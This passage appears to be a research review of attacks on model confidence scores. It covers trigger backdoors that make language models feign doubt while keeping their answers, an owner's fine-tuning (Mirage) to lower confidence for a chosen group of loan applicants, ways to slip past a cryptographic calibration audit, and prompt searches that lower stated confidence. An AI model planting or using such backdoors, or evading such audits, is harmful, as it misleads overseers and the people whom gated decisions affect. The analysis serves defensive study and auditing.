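The second test uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of options instead of a single answer. The set should contain the right option at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In the simplest version, the operator takes questions with known answers and finds a cutoff such that the right option has at least that probability in 90% of them. For a new question, the set includes every option whose probability reaches the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.15, the set contains one option for the confident distribution above and all four for the nearly flat one.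 The attack succeeds if the backdoored model's set is larger than the original model's.

Zeng and colleagues report the lower of the two rates, which makes the high figures more convincing than the entropy test alone would. A rate of 100% means the set grew by at least one option on every question, which a trivial change in probabilities would rarely achieve. But growth from one option to two counts as much as growth from one to six, so an operator can't tell from a success rate how many answers a particular gate would reject.

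The low figures are harder to interpret. Any change to a prompt's wording shifts a model's probabilities a little. If a meaningless change raised entropy as often as it lowered it, the success rate on the entropy test would be about 50%. Mistral's 57.2% on biomedical questions might be little more than noise if it comes from that test. A fair baseline would be how often the same trigger raises entropy in the clean model, but the published results don't include one.

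### Whether the answers stayed the same

Both tests count a question as a success if the model becomes less certain, even if it also switches to another option. The evidence that answers stayed the same comes from comparing accuracy with and without the trigger, and in several cases the two accuracies differ considerably.

With inserted text, Mistral's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 63.4%, so the trigger changed at least 11.2% of its answers. Qwen2 lost 6.8 points on the main test and 14.8 on the biomedical questions. Yi gained three points, which also means that some of its answers changed. These differences are lower limits on how many answers changed, because accuracy stays the same if the trigger turns one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right. The paper doesn't report the direct measure, which is the share of questions on which the model chose the same option with and without the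 trigger.

The syntax and style triggers look better by this standard, since neither changed any model's accuracy by more than two points. All five drops of more than five points came with inserted text, in Mistral and Qwen2. The attack therefore preserves answers better with some triggers and models than with others, and the abstract's statement that the top prediction stays unchanged describes the attack's aim more accurately than its results.

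Accuracy probably drops because the training loss leaves the recorded answer only slightly more probable than the other options. A model that gives its answer a probability of 0.90 can misjudge an option by several hundredths and still choose the same answer, but if the answer has 0.20 and its rivals have 0.16, an error of that size can change the choice. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models tend to favour certain option letters whatever the options say, and this bias would matter most when the probabilities are nearly equal. An attacker could leave the answer a wider lead, but confidence would then fall less.

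Even a perfectly trained backdoor would preserve the answer only under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable option. If there are six options and the original answer is 0.04 more probable than each of the others, a system that samples its answer would return the original one about a fifth of the time.

### Three attempts to remove the backdoor

Zeng's group tried three defences, all on Mistral with the inserted-text trigger.

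| Defence | What it does | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% |
| Clean fine-tuning | Trains the model further on 2,000 new questions without the trigger | 100% |
| ONION | Uses a small language model to find and delete words that make the prompt less natural | 98% |
| Pruning | Sets the 20% of weights closest to zero to exactly zero | 76.8% |

Clean fine-tuning fails because its questions don't contain the trigger. The model's response to the trigger never enters the loss, so training does little to change it. To remove the behaviour, the operator would need to train on examples containing the trigger, and so would need to know what it is.

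ONION should have worked best against an inserted trigger string like this one, because it looks for out-of-place words. It would probably do worse against triggers that change the syntax, since they leave no odd words to delete, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test it on those.

Pruning helped most, but the attack still succeeded on about three in four questions. The model's accuracy after pruning isn't reported, so we don't know how much pruning reduced it. Mistral may also have been an easy case for the defender, because its backdoor weakened more than the other models' did when the prompt or subject changed. The experiments didn't include general detectors that search a model for hidden triggers.

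Zeng and colleagues show that someone who can retrain a model can change its confidence without changing its answers, which is a reason to distrust models from unknown sources. They conclude that calibration on multiple-choice questions is inherently fragile and that evaluations should move towards more realistic tasks. The claim of inherent fragility goes beyond their evidence, because an untampered model might still be quite well calibrated on such questions.

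### Backdoors that create false confidence

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists Zeng's attack among backdoors planted by fine-tuning. Rabanser and colleagues' Mirage also creates false doubt, but for inputs that a model's owner selects by their content instead of by a trigger. Little has been published since 2024 on backdoors that raise confidence and keep the answer. This is surprising, because false confidence is what lets a wrong answer pass a confidence check. The form of Zeng's loss does not rule out such a backdoor. The paper's abstract describes a target distribution that the attacker defines in advance, although the experiments use only nearly uniform ones. Raising confidence should also be less likely to change the answer than lowering it, because it widens the top option's lead.

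The closest evidence comes from backdoors that change the answer. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) examined published models that had learned to answer true-or-false questions wrongly when the user's message contained an irrelevant detail (a certain kind of first name, an informal greeting or a time of day). The training had targeted only the answers. Asad and colleagues then asked each model to rate how likely its answer was to be correct on a ten-step scale, which they converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

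They tested twelve combinations of model and trigger, each on 200 clean and 200 triggered questions. Six met the conditions set in advance: at least 90% accuracy on clean questions, at most 60% on triggered ones, and reliably readable confidence reports. The AUROC in the table compares correct answers to clean questions with false answers to triggered ones.

| Model | Trigger | Average stated confidence in false answers | AUROC |
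|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | First name | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Time of day | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Greeting | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Time of day | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | First name | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Greeting | 0.45 | 0.85 |

All six stated confidence figures are far higher than the 0.05 to 0.12 that other models reported for false answers Asad's group had openly instructed them to give. The backdoored models had no instruction to lie, and their written reasoning usually presented the false answer as correct.

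The Qwen model with the first-name trigger is the most serious case. Its average stated confidence was 0.87 for false answers and 0.89 for correct ones, and token probabilities didn't distinguish them either. A gate using either score would have accepted false answers about as often as correct ones. In the other five combinations, stated confidence still distinguished false answers from correct ones to some degree, and token probabilities often did so better.

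These backdoors change the model's answer and, at worst, leave its confidence unchanged, which is the reverse of an answer-preserving attack. They show that a trigger can make a model highly confident in false answers even without training aimed at confidence, but they don't show whether a trigger can raise its confidence in a mistake it was already making. An accuracy test that included the trigger would catch these backdoors but would miss one that changed only confidence.

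*AutoBackdoor* (2025) tested a related attack in free-form writing, training models to claim that a fast-food chain is a famous AI company when a trigger is present. With 100 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on Llama 3.1, 100% on Mistral and 44% on Qwen2.5. The stated aim was to produce falsehoods that sound highly confident, but the experiment scored the false claim and the quality of the text. It didn't measure the model's confidence, which may differ from how confident the text sounds.

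### Why free-form answers are harder

Zeng's attack only has to control the probabilities of a few tokens at a single position, because the answer is one letter. In a free-form answer, the same method would have to spread probability over the whole vocabulary at every position. With tens of thousands of tokens, the correct token would have almost no probability, and a system that samples its output would produce nonsense.

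Zeng and colleagues identify a different obstacle, the lack of an agreed definition of uncertainty in open-ended writing. Varied answers to a factual question suggest that the model is unsure, but varied openings for a story may only show that it is inventive. An attacker therefore has to choose which confidence score to target before writing a loss function.

Other work shows that fine-tuning can achieve parts of such an attack. *BadReasoner* (2025) describes a backdoor that lengthens the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The reasoning was two to four times as long as normal at one trigger strength and three to five times as long at a higher strength, while the model kept its ability to reason. A trigger can thus change a property of free-form output to different degrees without ruining the answers, but the property here was length, and the attack was meant to waste computing time.

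*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) changes sampling-based confidence directly, but for a benign purpose and without a trigger or attacker. Its fine-tuning encourages more varied answers to expose errors that a model repeats in every sample. This made low semantic entropy less common on false answers, which helped detectors find them. The work shows that training can change semantic entropy on free-form answers, although making the samples more varied also changes the answers.

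An attacker may not need to change any score that a user sees. *CORVUS* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning can hide the internal signals that some hallucination detectors use. No published backdoor study yet appears to have both shown a trigger that changes a measured confidence score on free-form text and checked that the answer stays the same.

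## A model owner who lowers confidence for chosen inputs, and an audit against it

A company that trains and runs its own model can distort confidence scores without a trigger, because it can choose the affected inputs by their content. Rabanser and colleagues describe a lender that trains its model to give low confidence for applicants from a group the lender would rather not serve, so that the confidence gate sends them into a slow review. Refusing them openly could prompt a discrimination investigation, but with this method the regulator sees few outright refusals. The model also passes an accuracy check, because it still predicts correctly who would repay.

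### A shift in one region and nowhere else

A lemma in the same work establishes that an owner can always alter a network in roughly this way. Take a network with logits $f(x)$ for an input $x$, and a region $S$ that consists of all inputs whose chosen features lie between set bounds, such as an age between 18 and 35 and a credit score between 300 and 600. The owner can then build a second network with

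$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) + c & \text{if } x \in S \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a fixed list of numbers, one per class. None of them may be negative, but this hardly restricts the owner. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so raising the rival classes lowers confidence in the top one.

The proof adds a few neurons to the original network for each feature. One set outputs zero when the feature is below the lower bound, and its output rises quickly to a maximum above that bound and stays there. A second set outputs zero above the upper bound, and its output rises quickly to a maximum below that bound and stays there. Another neuron adds the two outputs and subtracts slightly less than their combined maximum, so it is active only if the feature lies between the bounds. Later layers carry this signal to the output, where it adds the chosen amount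 to each logit. The network's output can't jump between values, so the shift grows from zero to its full size in a margin just inside the boundary, which the owner can make as thin as they like.

The lemma controls how the logits move, but it doesn't guarantee that every label stays the same. Suppose the model's "repay" logit exceeds its "default" logit by 3 for one applicant, which gives a confidence of 0.95. If $c$ adds 2.5 to "default", the lead shrinks to 0.5 and the confidence to 0.62. But if another applicant in the same region has a lead of only 2, the same shift changes the answer to "default". To avoid this, the owner would have to divide the region into smaller pieces with different shifts, and each added piece needs more neurons.

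The altered network in the lemma is still a valid network, and a correct calculation with its weights produces the artificially low confidence. An auditor therefore can't show that low confidence is genuine just by proving that the score came from the lender's model.

### Training the doubt into the model

Mirage, the practical version of the attack, replaces the extra neurons with fine-tuning. Write $P(x)$ for the model's probabilities and $y$ for the correct class. The loss on each training example is

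$$\ell(x, y) = \begin{cases} -\ln P_y(x) & \text{if } x \notin S \\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(x) \,\|\, T_y\bigr) & \text{if } x \in S \end{cases}$$

Outside the region, this is the usual cross-entropy loss. Inside, it pulls the model's probabilities towards a nearly uniform target $T_y$ with the same shape as the one in Zeng's trigger attack. The correct class gets $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)/K$ and each of the others gets $(1-\varepsilon)/K$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the lead of the correct class. With four classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the correct class gets 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325 and the others get 0.225 each. The correct class still has the highest probability, so the label stays the same, but any gate with a threshold above 0.325 rejects the answer. A fully uniform target would give every class 0.25, which would make the label arbitrary.

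Mirage's target favours the true label, whereas Zeng's favours the clean model's own answer. The lender therefore needs labelled training data to use Mirage. Training towards the true label also pushes the model to correct its mistakes inside the region, so Mirage is meant to preserve accuracy rather than each individual answer.

Flattening the distribution lowers the loss far more than keeping the lead does. In the four-class example, a confident distribution of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 has a loss of about 0.73, while an even one has a loss of 0.013. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, ordinary training error can therefore erase the lead. Rabanser and colleagues got good results with $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.2.

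They tested the attack on five classification tasks. For each one, they trained a model normally, calibrated it with temperature scaling and then fine-tuned it with Mirage. The first task used synthetic points in three clusters. In the second, the model sorted CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad categories, such as trees. In the third, it sorted faces from UTKFace into 12 age bands. The last two tasks used tables of personal data: Credit, to predict whether a borrower will repay, and Adult, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. In the table below, the intended confidence comes from the target formula, and the last column shows the results with a plain uniform target.

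| Data | Group made uncertain | Share of data | Intended confidence | Accuracy in the group, before → after | Accuracy in the group, uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | A rectangle in one cluster | 5.3% | 0.43 | 100% → 100% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Willows | 1.0% | 0.19 | 91.98% → 92.15% | 6.1% |
| UTKFace | White men | 22.9% | 0.22 | 61.68% → 61.75% | 9.1% |
| Credit | Under 35, credit score below 600, seeking a home improvement loan | 2.2% | 0.60 | 93.61% → 93.73% | 51.3% |
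| Adult | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 0.55 | 76.32% → 76.25% | 50.8% |

The attack lowered confidence in the affected groups on all five tasks. Accuracy in those groups barely changed, and overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on every task. The paper plots the confidence scores, which cluster around a level set by $\varepsilon$, but doesn't give averages. The attack also worked on other groups, including orchids, women's faces and loans over $20,000.

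With the uniform target, accuracy in each group fell almost to the level of guessing. An auditor who tested the group's accuracy would notice this immediately, but might miss it if they checked only overall accuracy, which fell from 84.0% to 82.4% on CIFAR-100.

### Measuring calibration on reference data

A model that is right 94% of the time about a group but reports a confidence of 0.60 is miscalibrated. The audit, Confidential Guardian, checks for this mismatch by running the model on a reference dataset of examples with known answers and measuring the calibration error in each confidence bin. The table gives the overall expected calibration error (ECE) before and after Mirage, and the gap in the bin that contains the intended confidence.

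| Data | ECE before | ECE after | Gap in the targeted bin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.372 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 |
| UTKFace | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Credit | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Adult | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 |

The overall ECE is poor at revealing the manipulation because a small group contributes little to it. The paper suggests that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, and at 0.03 the manipulated Credit and Adult models would both pass. The audit algorithm therefore tests every bin separately, and the gaps of 0.114 and 0.092 would fail.

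But the stricter test may also fail unmanipulated models. The largest gap in any bin is at least as big as the ECE, which is an average of the gaps. Three of the five untouched models had an ECE above 0.03, so they would fail at that tolerance. Small bins add false alarms by chance. If a bin holds 100 answers and about 55% are right, the standard error of its accuracy is about 0.05 from sampling alone. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of manipulation. They don't report how often the audit would catch manipulated models or wrongly flag unmanipulated ones at a fixed tolerance.

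An attack that changed scores only for willows would be harder to detect from the overall ECE than the CIFAR-100 result suggests. Willows make up 1% of the pictures, and moving one picture's score can change at most two bins, so altering only the willows could raise the ECE by no more than 0.02. It rose by 0.116, so fine-tuning also damaged calibration on other pictures.

Detection also depends on how far the owner lowers confidence. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the gap in the targeted bin on Credit falls to 0.042, but the group's scores overlap so heavily with everyone else's that the gate can no longer single the group out. The strongest attack that keeps the labels is the easiest to detect. A uniform target is an exception because it lowers the model's accuracy in the group along with its confidence. On CIFAR-100 this left a gap of only 0.069, so an auditor needs to check accuracy as well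 as calibration.

### Proving that the scores are real

A dishonest lender could invent well-calibrated scores for the auditor or run a clean model during the audit. Lenders want to keep their weights secret, so instead of handing over the model, they use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that a particular hidden model produced the scores and that every bin passed.

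The lender first commits to its model, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. The protocol then attaches a tag to every hidden number in the calculation. For a number $v$, the lender holds $v$ and a tag $M$, while the auditor holds two secret keys $\kappa$ and $\Delta$ that satisfy

$$M = \kappa + \Delta v$$

To pass off a different number $v'$, the lender would have to produce the tag $M + \Delta(v' - v)$, which requires knowing $\Delta$. The sum of two tags is a valid tag for the sum of the two numbers, so the parties can add hidden numbers without exchanging messages, but they do need to exchange messages to multiply them.

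For each reference example, the lender proves that the committed model gives certain probabilities. The protocol then adds up the number of examples, the correct answers and the confidence in each bin, all in hidden form. For a bin with $n_b$ examples, $A_b$ correct answers and total confidence $C_b$, it checks

$$|A_b - C_b| \le \alpha\, n_b$$

where $\alpha$ is the public tolerance. This is the usual comparison of accuracy with average confidence, multiplied by $n_b$ to avoid a division. At the end the auditor learns only whether all the bins passed.

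The time and data transfer an audit needs depend mainly on the size of the model. On a laptop that simulated both parties, the proof took 0.033 seconds per example for the synthetic data, 0.42 for Credit and 0.73 for Adult. For all the reference examples, that comes to about 14 seconds, one hour and two hours, respectively. For the ResNet-50 that judged faces, the proof was estimated to take 333 seconds and transfer 1.27 gigabytes per picture. An audit with all 4,741 reference faces would take 18 days and transfer about six terabytes, so the auditor would need faster hardware or a smaller set.

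A passed audit protects an applicant only if the lender uses the same model afterwards, so the lender would have to prove for each decision that the score came from the committed weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants at a meeting on AI verification gave this problem considerable attention, because a third party's evaluation may no longer be valid once the developer modifies the model.

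### What the audit can miss

The audit's reference data must include the affected group. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the group from the reference set, the attack became much harder to detect. Even with the whole group removed, a slight underconfidence remained, probably because fine-tuning also affected similar inputs. The network in the lemma would not show this underconfidence, because it matches the original exactly outside the region.

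An auditor of a lender can at least guess which groups to include, such as those that discrimination law protects. If the lender provides the reference data, the audit is cheaper, but the auditor has to trust the lender to choose representative examples. Guessing is nearly hopeless with a triggered backdoor like Zeng's, because the affected region consists of prompts that contain the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no such prompts, so the model would pass with a genuine proof.

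Bins can also hide underconfidence in a group that the reference data includes. On the Adult dataset, the group's accuracy was 76% and the intended confidence was 0.55, so the expected gap is about 0.21, but the measured gap in that bin was 0.092. This is probably because the bin also contains people whose income really is hard to predict, and they reduce the gap. Checking calibration separately for each suspected group would avoid this.

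An owner could exploit the averaging by mixing wrong answers into the same confidence bin. Suppose the model is right about 94 of 100 applicants, and the owner lowers its confidence in all 100 answers to 0.60. If the owner also assigns 0.60 to 57 wrong answers about other people, the bin holds 94 correct answers out of 157, or about 60%, and looks well calibrated. The owner would need to predict where the model is wrong, which is hard for new applicants. The experiments didn't test this strategy.

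### From classifiers to language models

All the experiments used classifiers, except for one synthetic example in which the model predicts a number and the attack widens its error range. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, doesn't extend Mirage to language models, and nobody else appears to have published such an extension. The attack would probably work on multiple-choice questions, because Zeng's experiments already trained language models towards a target of the same shape. An owner could apply that training to every question on a chosen subject instead of every prompt with a trigger.

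The calibration half of the audit is easy to carry out on a language model but harder to interpret, because it assumes that an untampered model is well calibrated. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used on-device model through its public interface, without cryptography. The model's confidence signal stayed near one level and didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. With a tolerance of a few hundredths, many untampered language models would fail, so a failure would be weak evidence about the owner's intentions. Comparing calibration between groups within the same model would be more informative than using a fixed tolerance.

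The cryptographic half of the audit now takes much less computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 processor. At that speed, a reference set of 10,000 questions with 1,024 tokens each would take roughly 26 hours. By default, however, each proof checks only that one token was the model's top choice. That would verify the letter of a multiple-choice answer but not its probability, which Mirage changes.

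Other kinds of confidence score need different proofs. Verbalized confidence is part of the output text, so a proof that covers every token also covers the stated percentage. Solberg's system, Sable, provides these proofs and also checks random sampling, so it could verify the repeated answers behind a sampling-based score. It took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model. Sable's proofs also cover an integer version of the model, not the original, and the two versions' top tokens differ at about 14% of positions. An auditor would therefore have to measure calibration on the integer version.

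*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that leaves the provider's serving software unchanged and checks random samples of the computation. Its first version doesn't cover token probabilities. At the default settings, it also accepts a response even if just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. A provider could therefore replace the one or two tokens that state a confidence and still pass.

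None of these systems would detect false doubt that training has built into the weights, for the reason the lemma gives. Rabanser suggests using proofs of training, which would certify the loss and settings used to train a model and so expose a Mirage term. In 2025 such proofs were feasible only for simple models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies them to language models and reports proof times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with a little over a billion parameters, but these times are for a forward pass over 512 tokens, not a whole training run. An auditor would also have to examine the training data, because an owner could use an ordinary loss and still lower a group's confidence by flipping some of the group's labels. This method is harder to control and may reduce accuracy.

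## Searching for prompts that lower the confidence a model states

Zeng's trigger attack and Rabanser's Mirage both need control over a model's weights. Obadinma and Zhu studied what an attacker can do with prompts alone. They searched for small changes to a prompt that lower the model's verbalized confidence. They didn't try to raise it, because it was already so high that there was little room to increase it.

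### The reply contains the feedback

An attacker searching for a better prompt needs a way to tell whether each change helped. White-box attackers use gradients, and the black-box attacks on image classifiers used the probabilities that the classifier returned. Many commercial language models return neither, but some state their confidence in the reply, and the attacker can use that number instead. The attacker sends an altered prompt and keeps the change if the stated confidence falls. Each step needs only one reply, whereas a score such as semantic entropy would need several.

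Write $X$ for the question, $P$ for the instructions on how to answer it and $c$ for the stated confidence. The attacker looks for an altered question $X'$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } c(X', P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{sim}(X, X') > \tau$$

The function sim compares the meanings of the two texts, using a separate model that turns each one into a list of numbers. Obadinma and Zhu set $\tau$ at 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the two texts have the same meaning. An attacker can also run this search on the instructions by changing $P$ and leaving $X$ alone.

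An attacker would probably alter text that someone else will later send to a model, because people have little reason to lower its confidence in answers to their own questions. In one scenario from Obadinma and Zhu, a lawyer asks a model which old cases are relevant to a new one and reads only those it is confident about. Someone who can edit the case database could make the model less confident about relevant cases, so that the lawyer skips them. An attacker might also alter the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, or publish a worked example that a developer copies into a prompt. The experiments test attacks on the user's question, the system prompt and the worked example.

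### Changing words and characters

Two of the attacks begin by finding the words that matter most. The attacker deletes each word $x_i$ in turn, asks the question again and records how far the stated confidence falls:

$$I_i = c(X, P) - c(X_{\setminus i}, P)$$

Here $X_{\setminus i}$ is the question without that word. The attacker then goes through the words in descending order of $I_i$. The synonym attack tries several replacements for each word and keeps the one that lowers confidence most. The spelling attack makes changes such as swapping two letters or replacing a character with a lookalike. Both adapt older attacks that ranked words by their effect on a classifier's probabilities.

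The other two attacks skip the ranking. A typo attack scatters common typing errors through the text, and a word-edit attack goes through the words in order, replacing, moving or deleting them. All four attacks keep a change only if confidence falls and the text stays similar enough to the original. They also stop as soon as the model's answer changes, so they don't show how much further confidence might have fallen.

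### One phrase for many questions

These searches start over for each question. Obadinma and Zhu also looked for a single phrase that lowers confidence on any question when added to the system prompt. They call the phrase a trigger, although it works on an unmodified model with no backdoor.

One paper's attack uses a genetic algorithm that starts with random phrases made of words about uncertainty. The attacker adds each phrase to the prompt and measures the model's average stated confidence over a sample of questions. The attacker then keeps the phrases that lower it most, swaps parts between pairs of them to form new phrases, and changes some words at random. The cycle repeats with the new set. By the paper's formula, the search takes roughly 36,000 to 65,000 queries, but the attacker can reuse the finished phrase indefinitely.

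The search produces a string of unconnected words, which a filter might detect. A second version starts from ordinary sentences that hint at doubt and uses GPT-4 to combine and reword them.

### How far confidence fell

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as a check on larger models. All four date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of how the attack works than of how much it would lower a current model's stated confidence. The experiments used 200 questions from each of three sources: medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), a test of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA).

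The researchers asked for confidence in four ways. In the direct method, the model gives only an answer and a percentage. With chain-of-thought prompting, it reasons first. In the multi-step method, it states a confidence for each step of its reasoning, and the score is the geometric mean of the step confidences and the final confidence. In self-consistency, the model answers three times with some randomness, and the score is the average of the three stated confidences. The table shows results for the synonym attack on user questions, averaged over the two smaller models and the three datasets.

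| How the model is asked | Average confidence before | Questions on which it fell | Average drop over all questions | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 83.8% | 9.8% | 3.5 points | 10.4% |
| Chain-of-thought | 91.7% | 12.4% | 2.0 points | 11.9% |
| Multi-step | 70.0% | 52.6% | 11.7 points | 27.9% |
| Self-consistency | 91.4% | 42.5% | 5.9 points | 38.5% |

The multi-step method was the most vulnerable. It was also the least overconfident before the attack, so an operator who chose it for better calibration would have made the attack easier. The self-consistency figures probably overstate the attack's effect, because those scores vary between runs even with the same prompt, and a search that keeps every drop in confidence will keep some that happened by chance.

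Across all four attacks, the share of questions on which confidence fell ranged from under 5% to about 85%, depending on the setting. On average, the word-edit attack lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions, by 17.6 points on those questions and 7.6 points over all questions. Even these modest drops could affect a system that accepts only answers above a confidence threshold. The models rarely stated less than 50%, so a useful threshold has to be near the top of the scale, where a drop from 90% to 70% can turn an accepted answer into a rejected one.

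Changes to the system prompt or the worked example generally lowered confidence more than changes to the question. With the direct and chain-of-thought methods, the word-edit attack lowered average confidence by 4.8 points through the question, 9.0 through the worked example and 11.2 through the system prompt. Length may be part of the reason, since a system prompt gives the attacker more words to change. Successful attacks on the system prompt took 58 tries on average, compared with fewer than ten for a question. Random typos were an exception, lowering confidence by only 1.3 points in the worked example.

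The word-edit attack also affected the larger models. It lowered GPT-4o's confidence on 46.7% of questions, by 11.9 points, and Llama-3-70B's on 32.5%, by 13.2 points. It changed about a quarter of each model's correct answers, compared with 42% for the smaller models.

The effect on expected calibration error (ECE) was mixed. On GPT-4o, ECE rose in 16 of 24 comparisons. On Llama-3-70B it often fell, in one case from 0.300 to 0.187, because the model was overconfident and lowering its stated confidence brought it closer to its accuracy. The false-confidence attack on image classifiers could also improve ECE, by raising the confidence of underconfident models.

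The reusable phrases produced the largest drops, but not reliably. On Llama-3-8B, the strings of unconnected words lowered average confidence by 10.3 points and the natural sentences lowered it by 3.4. On GPT-3.5, the strings lowered it by 1.6 points and the sentences by 6.7. Random words about uncertainty, used as a control, lowered it by less than one point on either model, so the search contributed to the effect. The figure of up to 30% in the paper's introduction comes from a single setting, Llama-3-8B with chain-of-thought prompting, where average confidence fell by 29.5 points.

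### How often the answer changed too

In that same setting, every originally correct answer changed, as did 68% of the wrong ones, so the largest drop in the study did not come from an answer-preserving attack.

This result isn't strong evidence of an attack on answers either. The control phrase of random words already changed 82% of the correct answers and 71% of the wrong ones. The published percentages also fit together only if the model originally answered 11 of the 200 questions correctly, so "up to 100%" of correct answers means at most 11 questions. A score of 11 is far below what guessing would give, which suggests a problem with the format of the replies or the way the software read them.

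On average, the synonym attack changed 22.2% of correct answers and 34.9% of wrong ones, and the word-edit attack changed 42.0% and 74.0%. Wrong answers probably changed more often because the model preferred them less strongly. Some of the new answers may also be reasonable, because a sentence can lose a decisive word and still score above 0.8 for similarity, which can leave the model answering a different question.

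The natural sentences preserved answers much better. On GPT-3.5 with the multi-step method, their largest effect was to lower average confidence by 16.7 points while changing 5.1% of correct answers and 22.2% of wrong ones. This is closer to lowering confidence without changing answers, although an operator who compared answers with and without the sentence would still notice differences.

### Why stated confidence can move by itself

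A token-probability score is tied to the answer, because it can fall only so far before another option overtakes the chosen one. No such limit applies to a stated number. If the model writes an answer $a$ and then a confidence $c$, the probability of the two together is

$$p(a, c \mid X, P) = p(a \mid X, P)\; p(c \mid X, P, a)$$

The first factor determines the answer, and the second determines the confidence the model states given that answer. A change to the prompt can alter the second without altering the first, so a model can write "B, 10%" even if it gives B a probability of 0.95. But both factors depend on the prompt, and in chain-of-thought prompting they also depend on the same reasoning, so a change that redirects the reasoning can affect both.

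Several of the experiments show that stated confidence is only loosely connected to a model's answers. On a set of film reviews that other researchers had altered to cause mistakes, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 14 points but its stated confidence fell by at most five points. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted more and more words from questions, the answers changed steadily, but average confidence rose and fell within 15 points of its original level, and questions missing most of their words still received confident answers.

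They also compared Llama-3-8B's stated confidence with the probability it gave to its chosen option, and found that the correlation was weak in most cases and sometimes negative. On StrategyQA, the typo attack lowered average stated confidence from 43% to 20%, while average token-probability confidence rose from 92% to 96%. A gate that used token probabilities would probably have accepted the answers as readily as before, even though the attack had changed 71.5% of the originally correct ones.

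### What share of the damage preserves the answer

An appendix reports how far confidence fell on questions whose answer stayed the same. For Llama-3-8B with the direct method on TruthfulQA, the synonym attack lowered confidence by only 0.2 points, which Obadinma and Zhu compare with 19.3 points for successful attacks in general. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because a figure as small as 0.2 must be an average that includes questions on which confidence never changed. The equivalent average over all questions was 1.4 points.

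Combining these averages with the rates at which answers changed gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall in confidence came from questions whose answers stayed the same. For the synonym attack on Llama-3-8B, across all three datasets and four methods, about 68% of the answers stayed the same, and those questions account for about 41% of the total fall. That share was close to zero for chain-of-thought prompting on TruthfulQA but about two-thirds for the multi-step method on StrategyQA. The same estimate isn't possible for GPT-3.5, because its multi-step figures in the appendix repeat Llama's in a different order, which looks like a copying error.

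In a more direct test, the researchers reran the word-edit attack and rejected every edit that changed the chosen option. The table gives the average fall in stated confidence over all questions.

| Model | Answer free to change | Answer held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.2 points | 9.2 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 points | 5.0 points |

Holding the answer fixed therefore barely weakened the attack. This is the study's most important result for answer-preserving attacks, since it shows that black-box access is enough to create false doubt without changing the chosen option. The comparison slightly favours the restricted attack, which could continue through the whole question, while the original stopped at the first changed answer. The restricted attack's effect also varied. With the multi-step method, it lowered confidence on 58% to 72% of questions, by 17 to 26 points on those questions.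 When GPT-3.5 answered directly, its confidence fell by only about one point on average.

Attackers can keep the answer fixed in this way only if they run a separate search for each question. If they plant a reusable phrase instead, they can't check the answers to questions that users haven't asked yet.

### Defences that failed or made things worse

Obadinma and Zhu tested four defences against the natural-sentence phrases on Llama-3-8B. All four defences came from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training.

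Two of the defences alter every incoming prompt to try to break the attack. In the first, another language model paraphrases the prompt. For direct answers on MedMCQA, the attacker's phrase had lowered average confidence by less than one point, but after paraphrasing, confidence was 34.5 points below its original level. The paraphrase may have turned a vague hint of doubt into a clear one. It may also have damaged the instructions on how to reply, which could have lowered the average because the software recorded a very low confidence when it couldn't find a number. Paraphrasing also affected prompts that nobody had attacked, raising the average confidence of direct answers on StrategyQA by 24.8 points.

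The other defence that alters the prompt, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of it, changes random characters in each and combines the replies. That can work against a jailbreak, where the defence only needs the model to refuse. Here it changed the stated confidence on 72% to 100% of unattacked prompts and moved the average by up to 14 points. It also failed to protect the score from attack, which is unsurprising because typing errors were one of the attacks and SmoothLLM adds more of them.

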